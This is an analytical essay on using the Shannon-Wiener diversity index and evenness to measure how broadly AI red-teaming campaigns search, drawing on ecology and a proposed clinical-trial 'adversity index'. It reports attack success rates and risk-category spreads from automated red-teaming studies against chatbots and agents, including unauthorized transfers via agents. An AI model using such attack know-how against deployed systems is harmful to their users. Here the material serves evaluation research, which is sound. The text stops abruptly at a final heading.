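# The Shannon-Wiener index as a coverage measure for AI red-teaming, and why it ignores severity

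## What the Shannon-Wiener index measures

The Shannon-Wiener index, written H, summarises how a collection of items divides among categories. It rises with the number of categories and with how evenly the items are spread across them. Ecologists have used it since the late 1950s to compare the variety of species in different places, and zoo scientists apply it to the behaviour of captive animals. Some researchers now apply it to red-teaming, the practice of trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. They want to show that their attacks reach many kinds of failure, and they use H to measure this.

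### What a red-team campaign produces

A campaign is one organised round of red-teaming against one system. The testers, who may be people or other AI models, try many times to make the system fail, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each response. In practice the judge can be a person, a crude text match or another language model, and it makes mistakes. Each confirmed failure is a finding, which someone then assigns to a category such as privacy or hate. By the end, the evaluators have the number of attempts, the number of findings and the number of findings in each category.

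Red-teaming results are usually summarized by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail. Chouldechova and colleagues think many comparisons across studies use rates that aren't comparable. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how varied the successes were, and a hundred findings could all be versions of one weakness.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for measuring variety as well as success. It describes an automated red-teaming system of the same name, built largely at Google, for AI agents (models that act through tools such as email). A stripped-down version that only followed up leads from an initial survey of the target succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and produced 24 distinct findings. Another version, which only looked for new kinds of weakness, succeeded in 40.0% of attempts but produced 81 distinct findings. Ranking the two by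 success rate would therefore favor the version that found less than a third as much. The full system did better than either on both measures, succeeding in 52.4% of attempts and producing 96 distinct findings, so a team does not always have to trade success rate for variety.

Attacks can also become less varied as they become more successful over a campaign. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked three runs in which the defending model was updated twelve times. By the last check, the attack success rate had risen by between 0.58 and 0.81, while a ratio measuring attacker diversity (1 means no reduction) had fallen to about 0.62. The ratio was still between 0.79 and 1.08 at round 4, so most of the decline came later. Three runs is a small sample, though the final ratio was nearly the same in all of them.

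The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low. The team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change which risks a campaign covers. Readers of the results would therefore want a figure for how widely the testers searched.

The simplest such figure is a count of the categories reached. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this count out of six threat categories and reports severity separately. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reached all nine of its risk categories within the first 500 successful attacks. After that, the count could not rise, however unevenly later findings were spread across the categories. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) pairs the success rate with a score for how little wording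 its prompts share, but this score describes the attempts, and differently worded prompts can all expose the same weakness. H is calculated from the number of findings in each category, so it can still change after every category has been reached.

### From messages to plankton

H began as a tool for engineers. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to measure how uncertain someone is about which outcome will occur when all they know is the probability of each. He asked three things of such a measure. Small changes in the probabilities should make only small changes in H. Among equally likely outcomes, more outcomes should mean a higher H. And if a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the H of the whole should be the weighted sum of the H of the parts. Shannon then proved that only one formula satisfies all three, give or take a constant that sets the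 unit:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Logarithms to base 2 give H in bits; ecologists mostly use natural logarithms, as in the formula above. An outcome with probability zero adds nothing. H is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. Shannon did not rely much on the proof and thought the real justification for H lay in its consequences.

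The Spanish ecologist Ramon Margalef brought the formula into biology. According to *The Introduction of Entropy and Information Methods to Ecology by Ramon Margalef* (Sherwin and Prat i Fornells, 2019), he had already devised an index from the number of species and the sample size, but it ignored how common each species was. In 1957 he proposed replacing Shannon's probabilities with each species' share of the community, and he tried this on marine phytoplankton from the coasts of Spain. His Spanish-language paper came out in English a year later as *Information theory in ecology* (1958). Used this way, the formula measures how hard it is to predict the species of the next organism in a sample, just as Shannon used it to measure how hard it is to predict the next letter in a message.

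Shannon acknowledged a heavy debt to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which is the argument for the name "Shannon-Wiener". Many ecologists write "Shannon-Weaver" instead, after Warren Weaver, who wrote the second half of the 1949 book that reprinted Shannon's paper. Spellerberg and Fedor (2003), in *A tribute to Claude Shannon (1916–2001)*, attribute the confusion to the book's joint authorship, the similar surnames and the habit of copying references without checking the original. In a database of biological literature for 1993 to 2002, they found "Shannon-Wiener" 214 times, "Shannon-Weaver" 165 times and "Shannon" alone 1,105 times.

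### A worked example

Suppose a campaign ends with 100 findings in five failure categories.

| Category | Findings | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.306 |
| B | 20 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| D | 5 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| E | 5 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 1.158 |

So H is 1.158. Category B adds slightly more to it than category A does, even though B has only a third as many findings. This is because each term multiplies a category's share p by −ln p, which measures how surprising a finding in that category would be, and the product peaks at a share of about 37%.

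Shannon's rule about successive choices gives a check on the sum. The first choice is whether a finding belongs to A or to one of the others, a 60/40 split with an H of 0.673. The second choice, which applies only to the 40% outside A, is which of the remaining four it belongs to. Those four make up one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth of that 40%, which gives an H of 1.213. Adding 0.673 to 40% of 1.213 gives 1.158 again.

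In base 2, the same H is 1.67 bits, which is roughly the average number of yes/no questions a good guesser needs to identify the category of a randomly drawn finding. Asking "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", and so on down the list takes 1.7 questions on average.

If every category had 20 findings, each of the five terms would be 0.322 and H would be 1.609, or ln 5, the maximum for five categories. Evenness is H divided by its maximum, ln K, where K is the richness, or number of categories. It runs from 0 (everything in one category) to 1 (equal shares), and here it is 1.158 / 1.609, or 0.72. K can count every category on the list or only those with findings. The choice makes no difference here because all five categories have findings, but it often matters. If the testers had started from a list of ten categories and left five empty, H would still be 1.158, but evenness over the full list would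 be 0.50.

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two findings drawn at random fall in different categories. Square each share and add up the squares to get the chance of a match, 0.415, then subtract from 1. The result is 0.585, against 0.8 for equal counts. Category A alone supplies 0.36 of that 0.415, so the Gini-Simpson index depends heavily on the largest category. (This calculation puts the first finding back before drawing the second. Without putting it back the answer is 0.591, and He and colleagues report that version, which corrects for small samples.)

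### Why ecologists convert H

A raw H is hard to interpret. Brereton and Fernandez (2022), in *Investigating Unused Tools for the Animal Behavioral Diversity Toolkit*, remark that a value of 2.30 may mean little to anyone unfamiliar with the index. Ten equally common behaviours would give that value, since ln 10 is about 2.30, and "ten" is much easier to grasp.

H can be converted to an effective number, exp(H), which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same H. The campaign above has five categories, but its H of 1.158 gives an effective number of 3.18, so it is about as varied as a campaign with slightly more than three equally common categories. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) defines diversity as the effective number and treats indices such as H as measures of something else.

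In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost compares treating entropy as diversity to using a sphere's radius in an engineering equation that calls for its volume. The radius is a good index of the volume, but substituting it gives the wrong answer. A community of sixteen equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one with eight, but its Shannon-Wiener index, H, is only a third higher (4 bits rather than 3).

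Percentage changes in H are even more misleading, as Leinster shows in *Measuring diversity* with an example he credits to Jost. An asteroid kills 90% of a continent's million equally common species, and H falls by about 17%. A bird eats one of the four equally common insect species in a patch of grass, and H falls by about 21%. In another of Leinster's examples, an oil company plans to wipe out all life on half of a group of islands, each with its own species. The company's lawyer can use H to argue that 83% of the diversity will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyer can use the same logarithms to argue that the company will destroy 83% of it. With effective numbers, diversity falls by 90% for the asteroid and 25% for the bird, and both lawyers get 50%.

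The effective number doubles, as it should, when every species is split into two equal halves, such as males and females, and each half is counted as a species. Splitting each of the five failure categories in the same way would raise exp(H) from 3.18 to 6.37 without any new findings, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of categories.

The effective number, exp(H), ranks two campaigns in the same order as H because it always rises when H does, but it changes what an evaluator can say about the size of the gap between them. It can also change the evenness score. Some ecologists divide the effective number by the richness instead of dividing H by ln K, which gives 0.64 rather than 0.72 for the example.

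### One scale for three measures

Richness, H and the Gini-Simpson index look like unrelated inventions. Mark Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) put them in one family, whose members all estimate an effective number of species and differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. The general formula for what ecologists now call Hill numbers has one adjustable setting, q:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

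At q = 0, every category counts as one, however small, so D is the richness. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H). At q = 2, it gives the inverse Simpson number, 1/Σpᵢ², which is the Gini-Simpson index in effective-number form. As q grows without limit, only the largest category matters. The table compares the worked example with two variants, one without its two rarest categories and one with equal counts in every category.

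| q | Measure | 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 60, 20, 10 | 20 in each of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Richness | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | exp(H) | 3.18 | 2.34 | 5 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson | 2.41 | 1.98 | 5 |
| No limit | 1 / largest share | 1.67 | 1.50 | 5 |

Dropping categories D and E reduces richness by 40%, exp(H) by 27% and the inverse Simpson number by 18%. Jost argues that q = 1, which gives exp(H), is special because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, while lower values of q favour rare species and higher values favour common ones. That is a reasonable argument for exp(H), but an evaluator need not give rare failures exactly that weight, and Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) tell ecologists that they have to choose the weighting themselves.

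The choice of q can reverse the ranking of two campaigns. A campaign with 34, 33 and 33 findings in three categories has an effective number of 3.00 at both q = 1 and q = 2. It ranks below the five-category campaign on exp(H) (q = 1), 3.00 against 3.18, but above it on inverse Simpson (q = 2), 3.00 against 2.41. Leinster recommends plotting D for the whole range of q, partly because a researcher who reports only one value of q might be tempted to pick the one that gives the nicest result.

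Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, question converting H to an effective number of species. They accept the conversion for conservation, where a hundred equally common species should count as twice fifty. But they argue that many ecological processes are not linear, and that one more species can matter far more to a community of five than to a community of five hundred. Raw H has that diminishing return built in. An evaluator could reasonably give more weight to a sixth kind of failure than to a sixtieth, as raw H does. But the effective number is the right measure for a statement such as "this campaign was twice as broad as the last one".

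### What goes into the index

H is calculated only from each category's share of the findings. It does not depend on the number of attempts or the total number of findings, so a campaign with 600, 200, 100, 50 and 50 findings has the same H as the worked example, 1.158. It also does not depend on which category has which share, or on how severe the failures are. Sixty privacy failures and five hate failures give the same H as five privacy failures and sixty hate failures. Shannon left out meaning deliberately, writing that it was "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telegraph line has to carry whatever message the sender picks.

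The index also ignores how similar the categories are. Leinster ends with this criticism of his own subject. A field of ten similar grasses seems less diverse than a field of ten very different plants, but with equal shares every Hill number is ten for both. He also notes that ecologists can use shares of total mass instead of shares of individuals, so that an elephant counts for more than an ant. They choose which shares to use before the calculation, and the formula stays the same.

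## The case from clinical trials for one number

Clinical trials also end with a long list of unwanted outcomes, called adverse events, and a count for each. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In *Adversity Index for Clinical Trials*, Paranjpe and Gore (2018) proposed summarising the list with the Shannon-Wiener index, H, which they renamed the adversity index. Both were statisticians at Cytel, which makes software for clinical trials, and they tried the index on four large trials run by drug companies.

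### Too many events to read

The people who plan a trial know what benefit they hope to see, such as lower blood sugar or longer survival, so they can choose a few outcomes to test in advance. But harms can be almost anything, so statisticians usually test only a handful of "events of special interest" for different rates between the arms of the trial (the groups of patients on different treatments), and report everything else as counts and percentages. An Eli Lilly trial in breast cancer recorded 208 types of event, and a Roche trial recorded 862. Eli Lilly's safety summary ran to more than 220 pages, and the safety tables of a Boehringer Ingelheim diabetes trial ran to more than 1,800.

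During a trial, a monitoring committee has very little time to review all this data and judge whether the harms are bad enough to stop the trial. Later, regulators weigh the drug's benefits against its risks without an agreed way to express the overall risk as a number. Testing every event type separately also risks false positives. With 500 types and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could make about 25 look different between two identical treatments.

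Long tables are still in use despite the proposal. Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, found that journal articles still relied mostly on tables of frequencies and percentages. *Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials* (2025) describes much the same practice five years later, with a few standard plots added. A good summary would therefore fill a gap.

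### From species to event types

Paranjpe and Gore noticed that ecologists had faced the same kind of data. A survey of a tropical forest can list hundreds of bird species, some seen once and some thousands of times, just as a trial can list hundreds of event types with the same range of counts. Event types correspond to species, the number of episodes to abundance, and the number of patients or patient-days to sampling effort. The standard medical dictionary groups event types under broader headings, as ecologists group species into genera and families. H needs no change, and each p is now one event type's share of all the episodes in an arm. The index counts episodes, not patients, so one patient with ten headaches adds ten episodes.

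Ecologists welcome a high H, but Paranjpe and Gore take a higher value to mean a less safe treatment. If every episode is of the same type, H is zero, which they say means that doctors know exactly where to direct their precautions, not that there is no risk. As the number of types grows, doctors have more to prepare for. If two treatments have the same number of types, the one with the more even spread leaves doctors less sure which event will come next.

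This argument is reasonable, and others had made part of it before. In *Population Analysis of Adverse Events in Different Age Groups*, Luo, Eldredge and colleagues (2016) argued that a wide variety of adverse events can make prevention and treatment more complicated and more costly. They measured variety by richness, a plain count of the event types recorded in each trial arm. Across 17,853 trials, arms with an average patient age in the twenties had about 18 types, and arms with an average age of 70 or over had about 56. Richness doesn't measure how evenly events are spread across types, and the claim about evenness is the more doubtful half of Paranjpe and Gore's reading.

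### Testing a difference between two arms

One clear advantage of H over a long table is that it comes with a standard error. For a large number of episodes N, the variance of H is approximately

Var(H) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ (ln pᵢ + H)²

The surprise of an event of type i is −ln pᵢ, and H is the average surprise. The sum in the formula measures how far the surprises scatter around that average, and dividing it by N gives the variance of H, as it would for any average. In the worked example, the campaign of 100 findings has an H of 1.158 and a sum of 0.761. The variance is therefore 0.0076, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.087. A rough 95% interval for H runs from 0.99 to 1.33, or 2.7 to 3.8 effective categories, which is a wide range for a campaign with only five categories.

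To compare two arms, Paranjpe and Gore divide the difference between their indices by its standard error:

z = (H₁ − H₂) / √(Var(H₁) + Var(H₂))

A z above about 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test has weaknesses that matter for their results. It treats every episode as an independent draw, but the Eli Lilly trial recorded 55,803 episodes in 521 patients, or about 107 each, and a patient who has been sick once is likely to be sick again. That makes the standard errors too small. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when the counts are exactly equal, because every term of the sum is zero. This would happen with 20 findings in each of five categories, even though the next hundred findings would be unlikely to split evenly. In a small sample, H also tends to be too low because some of the rarer types haven't turned up yet, and the standard error doesn't account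 for that.

### What the index showed in the four trials

The Eli Lilly trial compared two chemotherapy drugs, gemcitabine and paclitaxel, with paclitaxel alone. The adversity index was 3.64 for the combination (about 38 effective event types) and 3.48 for paclitaxel alone (about 32). The z for the difference is 13.67. The variance of the difference would have to be nearly fifty times larger before the result stopped being significant, so the result would probably remain significant even with a good deal of repetition within patients. The combination arm also had about 20% more episodes with almost the same number of patients, but the index does not measure that increase.

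The other trials are a better argument for the index because it picked up differences that the companies' own reports had not mentioned. In the Roche trial of bevacizumab for breast cancer, the higher dose had an index of 4.45 in patients under 40, against 4.21 for the lower dose and 4.19 for placebo. It was also significantly higher in patients over 65, but not in those aged 40 to 65. The company's report had discussed risks in older patients, but Paranjpe and Gore think the result for the youngest is new. In a GlaxoSmithKline trial of two diabetes drugs, women had a higher index on albiglutide than on liraglutide. The difference was already significant a third of the way through the trial and remained so at both later checks. Men showed no significant difference. The company had concluded that the two drugs had comparable safety profiles, but the index would have given a committee an early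 reason to look more closely at the women's events.

The Boehringer Ingelheim trial tested empagliflozin, another diabetes drug, in two sub-studies. Patients in the first were already taking metformin, and patients in the second were taking metformin and a sulphonylurea.

| Existing treatment | Sex | H, 10 mg | H, 25 mg | H, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Women | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.97 |
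| Metformin | Men | 4.07 | 4.25 | 4.32 |
| Metformin and sulphonylurea | Women | 4.04 | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Metformin and sulphonylurea | Men | 4.08 | 3.69 | 4.16 |

Paranjpe and Gore read the metformin sub-study as showing that both doses were less safe than placebo for women, while the 10 mg dose was safer than placebo for men. The company had reported that the drug's safety was similar to placebo's. Paranjpe and Gore suggest that it missed the difference between the sexes because it pooled their data.

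I'd expect that explanation to show up in the pooled figures, and it does not.

For men and women combined, the index for the metformin patients was 4.64 on 10 mg and 4.68 on 25 mg, compared with 4.49 on placebo. Both differences from placebo were significant, so combining the sexes had not hidden them.

The contrast between the sexes is also weaker than it looks. It does not recur in the second sub-study, where women showed no difference from placebo and men had a significantly lower index on 25 mg (about 40 effective event types against 64). In the first sub-study, the men's result for 10 mg has a p-value of 0.012, and the 25 mg result isn't significant. Paranjpe and Gore made sixteen comparisons in this trial, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value of about 0.003. They object to event-by-event testing partly because it produces false alarms, but searching through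 subgroups produces them too.

### The same drug at the same dose

The empagliflozin trial also contained something close to an experiment on the index. Two arms took the same 25 mg dose, but patients in the open-label arm knew what they were taking and patients in the blinded arm didn't. The open-label arm had only about a third as many patients.

| Group | H, blinded | H, open | Event types, blinded | Event types, open | exp(H)/K, blinded | exp(H)/K, open |
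|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, women | 4.25 | 3.02 | 95 | 23 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Metformin, men | 4.25 | 3.63 | 92 | 41 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| With sulphonylurea, women | 4.01 | 3.66 | 107 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| With sulphonylurea, men | 3.69 | 3.84 | 105 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The blinded arm looks less safe on H alone in three of the four groups. Paranjpe and Gore recognise that this comparison is unfair, because a smaller arm misses more of the rare events and so records fewer types. They therefore divide the effective number, exp(H), by K, here the number of types recorded in that arm, which gives the second of the two evenness scores that ecologists use. The open-label arm then looks less safe in all four groups. They conclude that evaluators should use H or exp(H) only when the arms have similar numbers of event types, though they do not say how similar, and the normalised score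 otherwise.

A small sample tends to lower H but raise the normalised score. In a small arm, many event types turn up only once or twice, so their counts look even. An arm with two episodes of different types would get the maximum normalised score of 1. The table shows this pattern of lower H and higher normalised score in the smaller arm. Patients may well report different events when they know which drug they are on, but these figures can't separate that effect from the difference in arm size. Comparing equal numbers of episodes from each arm would have been a fairer test.

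### Does a more even spread mean a less safe drug?

Paranjpe and Gore also calculated the index separately for each organ system, and one of these results directly tests their interpretation. The table shows the metabolic and nutritional events among the metformin patients.

| | 10 mg | 25 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | 6 | 2 | 23 |
| Low blood sugar | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Other types | 18 | 19 | 17 |
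| Total episodes | 45 | 22 | 41 |
| H | 1.84 | 2.11 | 1.49 |

The 25 mg arm had about half as many episodes as the placebo arm, and the entire reduction was in high blood sugar, the condition the drug is meant to treat. Yet the 25 mg arm's index is significantly higher (p = 0.002), which makes it less safe on Paranjpe and Gore's reading. The placebo arm scores better because more than half of its episodes were of one type.

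Shannon's rule about successive choices shows how much of the gap comes from high blood sugar. If the first choice is whether an episode is high blood sugar or something else, the H of everything else is 1.99 for 25 mg and 1.83 for placebo. Excluding high blood sugar therefore shrinks the gap from 0.62 to about 0.15, so most of the apparent loss of safety came from the drug lowering blood sugar. With only 20 and 18 episodes left, the remaining gap could easily be chance.

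The 10 mg arm shows the opposite failure. It had 21 episodes of low blood sugar compared with one on placebo, a difference that a monitoring committee needs to know about. But the index did not differ significantly from placebo (p = 0.076), because one large category had mostly replaced another and H does not depend on which category is large.

A drug that doubled the rate of every adverse event would leave the index unchanged. This is a serious problem for a measure of overall risk, and it gets worse when Paranjpe and Gore weigh benefit against risk by dividing a measure of the drug's benefit by H. In the Eli Lilly trial, patients on the combination went a median of 5.3 months before their cancer progressed or they died, against 3.5 months on paclitaxel alone, an advantage of 1.51 to 1. Dividing by H lowers that advantage only to 1.45, while dividing by the effective number, exp(H), would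 lower it to 1.29, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on which is used. A drug with a single type of adverse event, however deadly, would have an H of zero, and its ratio of benefit to risk would be infinite.

H still measures how unpredictable the next event is, which matters to a hospital deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't measure how much harm a drug does. The index can also prompt researchers to look at the counts. The metabolic result led Paranjpe and Gore to the blood sugar figures, and a similar result in the Roche trial led them to nosebleeds, which were much more common on bevacizumab. In both cases the useful information was in the counts, and the direction of the index added little.

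Paranjpe and Gore set limits that fit this narrower use. They want the index to supplement the study of events of special interest, and they accept that when those events alone make a drug unacceptable, as with thalidomide or Vioxx, the other events may not matter. They do not intend the index to identify particular event types or rare ones, and they warn that two trial arms with the same index can have quite different events. The index also leaves out severity, though they suggest calculating it within severity groups. These limits are sensible but hard to reconcile with the proposal that regulators use the same number to measure overall risk.

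### Little sign of uptake

The index does not seem to have been widely adopted. Phillips and colleagues reviewed statistical methods for adverse events in randomised trials, searching four databases up to October 2019. They found 44 articles proposing 73 methods, none of them a diversity index. The supplementary tables (*Additional file 5*) include five tests of the overall adverse event profile, the use Paranjpe and Gore had in mind, but all five compare event rates between arms, and one also accounts for severity.

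The omission is only weak evidence against the index. The review covered methods that flag possible drug reactions and excluded methods for weighing risk against benefit, so the adversity index may have fallen outside its scope, or the search may have missed it. But nobody appears to have published a reply to Paranjpe and Gore or reported an adversity index for a later trial, so their reading of H remains largely untested.

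Researchers have since applied the same formula to reports of side effects from drugs already on the market, apparently independently of Paranjpe and Gore, whom they do not cite. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of cutaneous adverse drug reactions for cetuximab, panitumumab, and necitumumab* (Sauer, Giedziun and colleagues, 2026) compares three cancer drugs that often cause rashes. It calculates H in bits over only the 20 most commonly reported skin reactions for each drug. Panitumumab scored 3.71, cetuximab 3.49 and necitumumab 3.12, equivalent to about 13, 11 and 9 equally common reactions. Stopping at 20 caps H and drops the rarest reactions, which may include the ones a safety reviewer most wants to see. When the researchers included reactions of every kind, cetuximab scored higher than panitumumab, 4.46 to 4.13.

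Sauer and colleagues are more cautious about these numbers than Paranjpe and Gore were about theirs. They call the analysis exploratory and warn that it is sensitive to the number of reports. Necitumumab had only 67 reports of skin reactions, and 12 of its 20 reaction types were reported only once. They attribute its apparently narrow range of reactions to limited use of the drug rather than to safety.

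Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, used evenness to describe four large databases of side-effect reports, without judging the drugs. Across the event types recorded in each database, evenness ranged from 0.65 to 0.71. They also measured it across drug-event pairs, where the Japanese database was the most even, at 0.88. It also had the smallest share of pairs statistically flagged as possible warnings, 9.8%, against 21.1% in the main American database, where evenness was 0.82. They explain this partly by the fact that an even spread leaves fewer reports for each pair, which makes a real problem harder to detect, although the total number of reports matters too. This lends some support to Paranjpe and Gore's worry about evenness, but it concerns how easily reviewers can spot a danger, not how dangerous the drugs are.

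## The case for evenness as a measure of red-team breadth

Red-teamers, like ecologists, treat a high Shannon-Wiener index as a good result. Paranjpe and Gore instead took an even spread of adverse events to mean a less safe drug, but their evidence for this was weak. The red-teaming argument is more modest because it uses evenness to judge how broadly the testers searched, rather than how safe the model is. If nearly all of a campaign's findings fall into one category, the testers may have found one weakness and kept exploiting it. Their success rate would look excellent and, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out, so could their raw count of discoveries.

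Evenness shows whether findings are concentrated in a few categories, and it takes little work to calculate. Evaluators who have already sorted their findings need only the count for each category, and anyone with the published counts can check the result. The score also makes it easy to compare two methods that used the same list of categories, even if one campaign was much larger.

Evenness also has an advantage over the success rate when the judge is unreliable. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and compared eight ways of judging the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. A judge that misses half the successes in every category halves the success rate. It doesn't change each category's share of the successes, so evenness stays the same. Real judges probably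 make more mistakes in some categories than in others, so evenness is only partly protected from judge error.

Breadth matters because developers train models on red-team findings. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared an existing automated attacker with a version modified to find more varied failures. They trained one copy of a model to refuse the existing attacker's prompts and another to refuse the modified attacker's, then tested each copy against the other attacker. The modified attacker succeeded in 31.28% of attempts against the first copy, while the existing attacker succeeded in only 0.07% against the second. The modified attacker's individual prompts may also have been stronger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. But we would expect this result if training on a narrow set of findings leaves other weaknesses in place.

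### Ruby Teaming

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) used evenness to compare its automated method with an earlier one, Rainbow Teaming. Both methods targeted Llama 2-chat 7B, a small Meta model now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each method filled an archive with 110 prompts, one for each combination of 11 risk categories and 10 attack styles. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, counted a prompt as successful only if the response violated the category assigned to that prompt.

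| Risk category | Successes out of 10, Rainbow | Successes out of 10, Ruby |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 4 | 4 |
| Non-violent crimes | 9 | 9 |
| Sex-related crimes | 8 | 9 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0 | 0 |
| Specialized advice | 0 | 7 |
| Privacy | 3 | 9 |
| Intellectual property | 8 | 8 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 9 | 9 |
| Hate | 5 | 8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8 | 10 |
| Sexual content | 5 | 8 |
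| Total | 59 | 81 |
| Evenness | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Gini-Simpson index, as published | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Toh and colleagues publish success rates, while their formula for evenness uses the number of successful prompts. Both give the same shares here because every category has ten prompts, so a rate of 0.7 means seven successes. A reader can therefore recompute the scores from the published rates. K is 11 because it counts every listed category, including those without findings. For Ruby, H is 2.281, and dividing by ln 11 (2.398) gives an evenness of 0.951. For Rainbow, H is 2.139, which gives 0.892. In effective numbers, Ruby's archive is as varied as one with 9.8 equally common categories, and Rainbow's as one with 8.5.

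The same check shows a small error in the Gini-Simpson index. Rainbow's value is 0.877, which rounds to 0.88, not 0.87, so Ruby's lead is about two points, not three.

About three quarters of Ruby's gain in evenness came from specialized advice, where Rainbow had no successes and Ruby had seven. If Ruby had also had none, its evenness would have been 0.907. Evenness registered the newly breached category, as a measure of breadth should.

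The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about the two methods. Toh and colleagues give results for only one archive per method. They also could not precisely reproduce the original Rainbow results, and they think this is mainly because they used a much smaller model to write the prompts. The difference in H is significant under the test that Paranjpe and Gore applied to drugs, with a z of about 3.0, but that test assumes that successes are independent draws and that any number of them can fall in one category.

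That second assumption is false here, which also makes Ruby Teaming a weaker test of the argument for evenness. No category can have more than ten successes, so 81 successes must reach at least nine categories. Even the most lopsided arrangement, with eight full categories and one success in a ninth, has an evenness of 0.884, almost as high as Rainbow's actual result. If all 110 prompts had worked, evenness would have been exactly 1. In an archive like this, a high success rate forces evenness up, so evenness cannot be used to detect an attacker that succeeds often by repeating itself in one category.

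A second set of prompts in the same paper had no such cap. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write variations on Ruby's 81 successful prompts and got 271, of which 61% worked. The number of prompts per category ranged from none for child sexual exploitation to 41 for indiscriminate weapons. Multiplying each category's success rate by its number of prompts gives about 166 successes, with an evenness of about 0.87. That is lower than the evenness of Rainbow's archive, even though all 271 prompts were based on Ruby's.

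If the shares were calculated from the success rates in this second set instead, evenness would be 0.93. The rates adjust for the number of attempts in each category, while the counts describe what the testers ended up with. Both measures are reasonable, but evaluators have to say which they used whenever the number of attempts varies between categories.

### ASPIRE

In ASPIRE, He and colleagues define an agent vulnerability as a combination of a consequence (such as an unauthorized transfer of money), a method of attack and an environment (such as a mailbox or calendar). A vulnerability counts as unique if at least one successful test supports it, and further successes with the same combination do not raise the count.

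This count gave the totals of 24, 81 and 96 for the three search strategies described earlier. The comparison is good evidence that a success rate can hide a narrow search. But it was the count, not evenness, that revealed the narrowness, and He and colleagues do not report evenness for the three strategies.

They report evenness, also called normalized entropy, and the Gini-Simpson index for four attacker models. They calculate both over confirmed unique vulnerabilities, so repeated successes with one combination cannot affect either score. The success rates in the table come from two agent test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

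| Attacker model | Success, AgentDojo | Success, AgentDyn | Consequence evenness | Consequence Gini-Simpson | Method evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 52.4% | 37.8% | 0.903 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.9% | 24.8% | 0.874 | 0.709 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.9% | 32.1% | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 42.3% | 0.593 | 0.475 | 0.768 |

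This table is better evidence for evenness than anything in Ruby Teaming. Three of the models had nearly the same success rate on AgentDojo, yet their consequence evenness ranged from 0.593 to 0.874. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had the highest AgentDyn success rate of the four models and the lowest evenness. A developer who picked an attacker by its AgentDyn success rate would have picked the one whose findings were most concentrated in a few kinds of consequence. The comparison is rough because the evenness scores aren't broken down by test suite.

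The concentration appears only in the consequences. Evenness across methods was between 0.765 and 0.794 for the four models, so an evaluator who looked only at methods would have concluded that all four were about equally broad.

The consequence categories also seem to have been very coarse. ASPIRE reached 43 different consequences in its main configuration, but the scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash cannot have been calculated over 43 categories. Its Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 means that a few categories hold most of the findings, which would limit evenness over 43 categories to about 0.67, yet its evenness was 0.903. Only a list of five categories, all with findings, can produce both scores. He and colleagues therefore probably sorted the consequences into five broad groups before calculating the indices. On that basis, Gemini-3.7-Flash's findings were as varied as if they were split equally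 among 4.3 groups, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's among 2.6. The scores do not measure how evenly the findings were spread within each group.

He and colleagues report both entropy and the Gini-Simpson index because they consider them complementary, with entropy more sensitive to rare categories and Gini-Simpson to common ones. In their results Gini-Simpson adds little, since both indices rank the four models in the same order on consequences. Both also rank Ruby and Rainbow in the same order.

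### What a missed category costs

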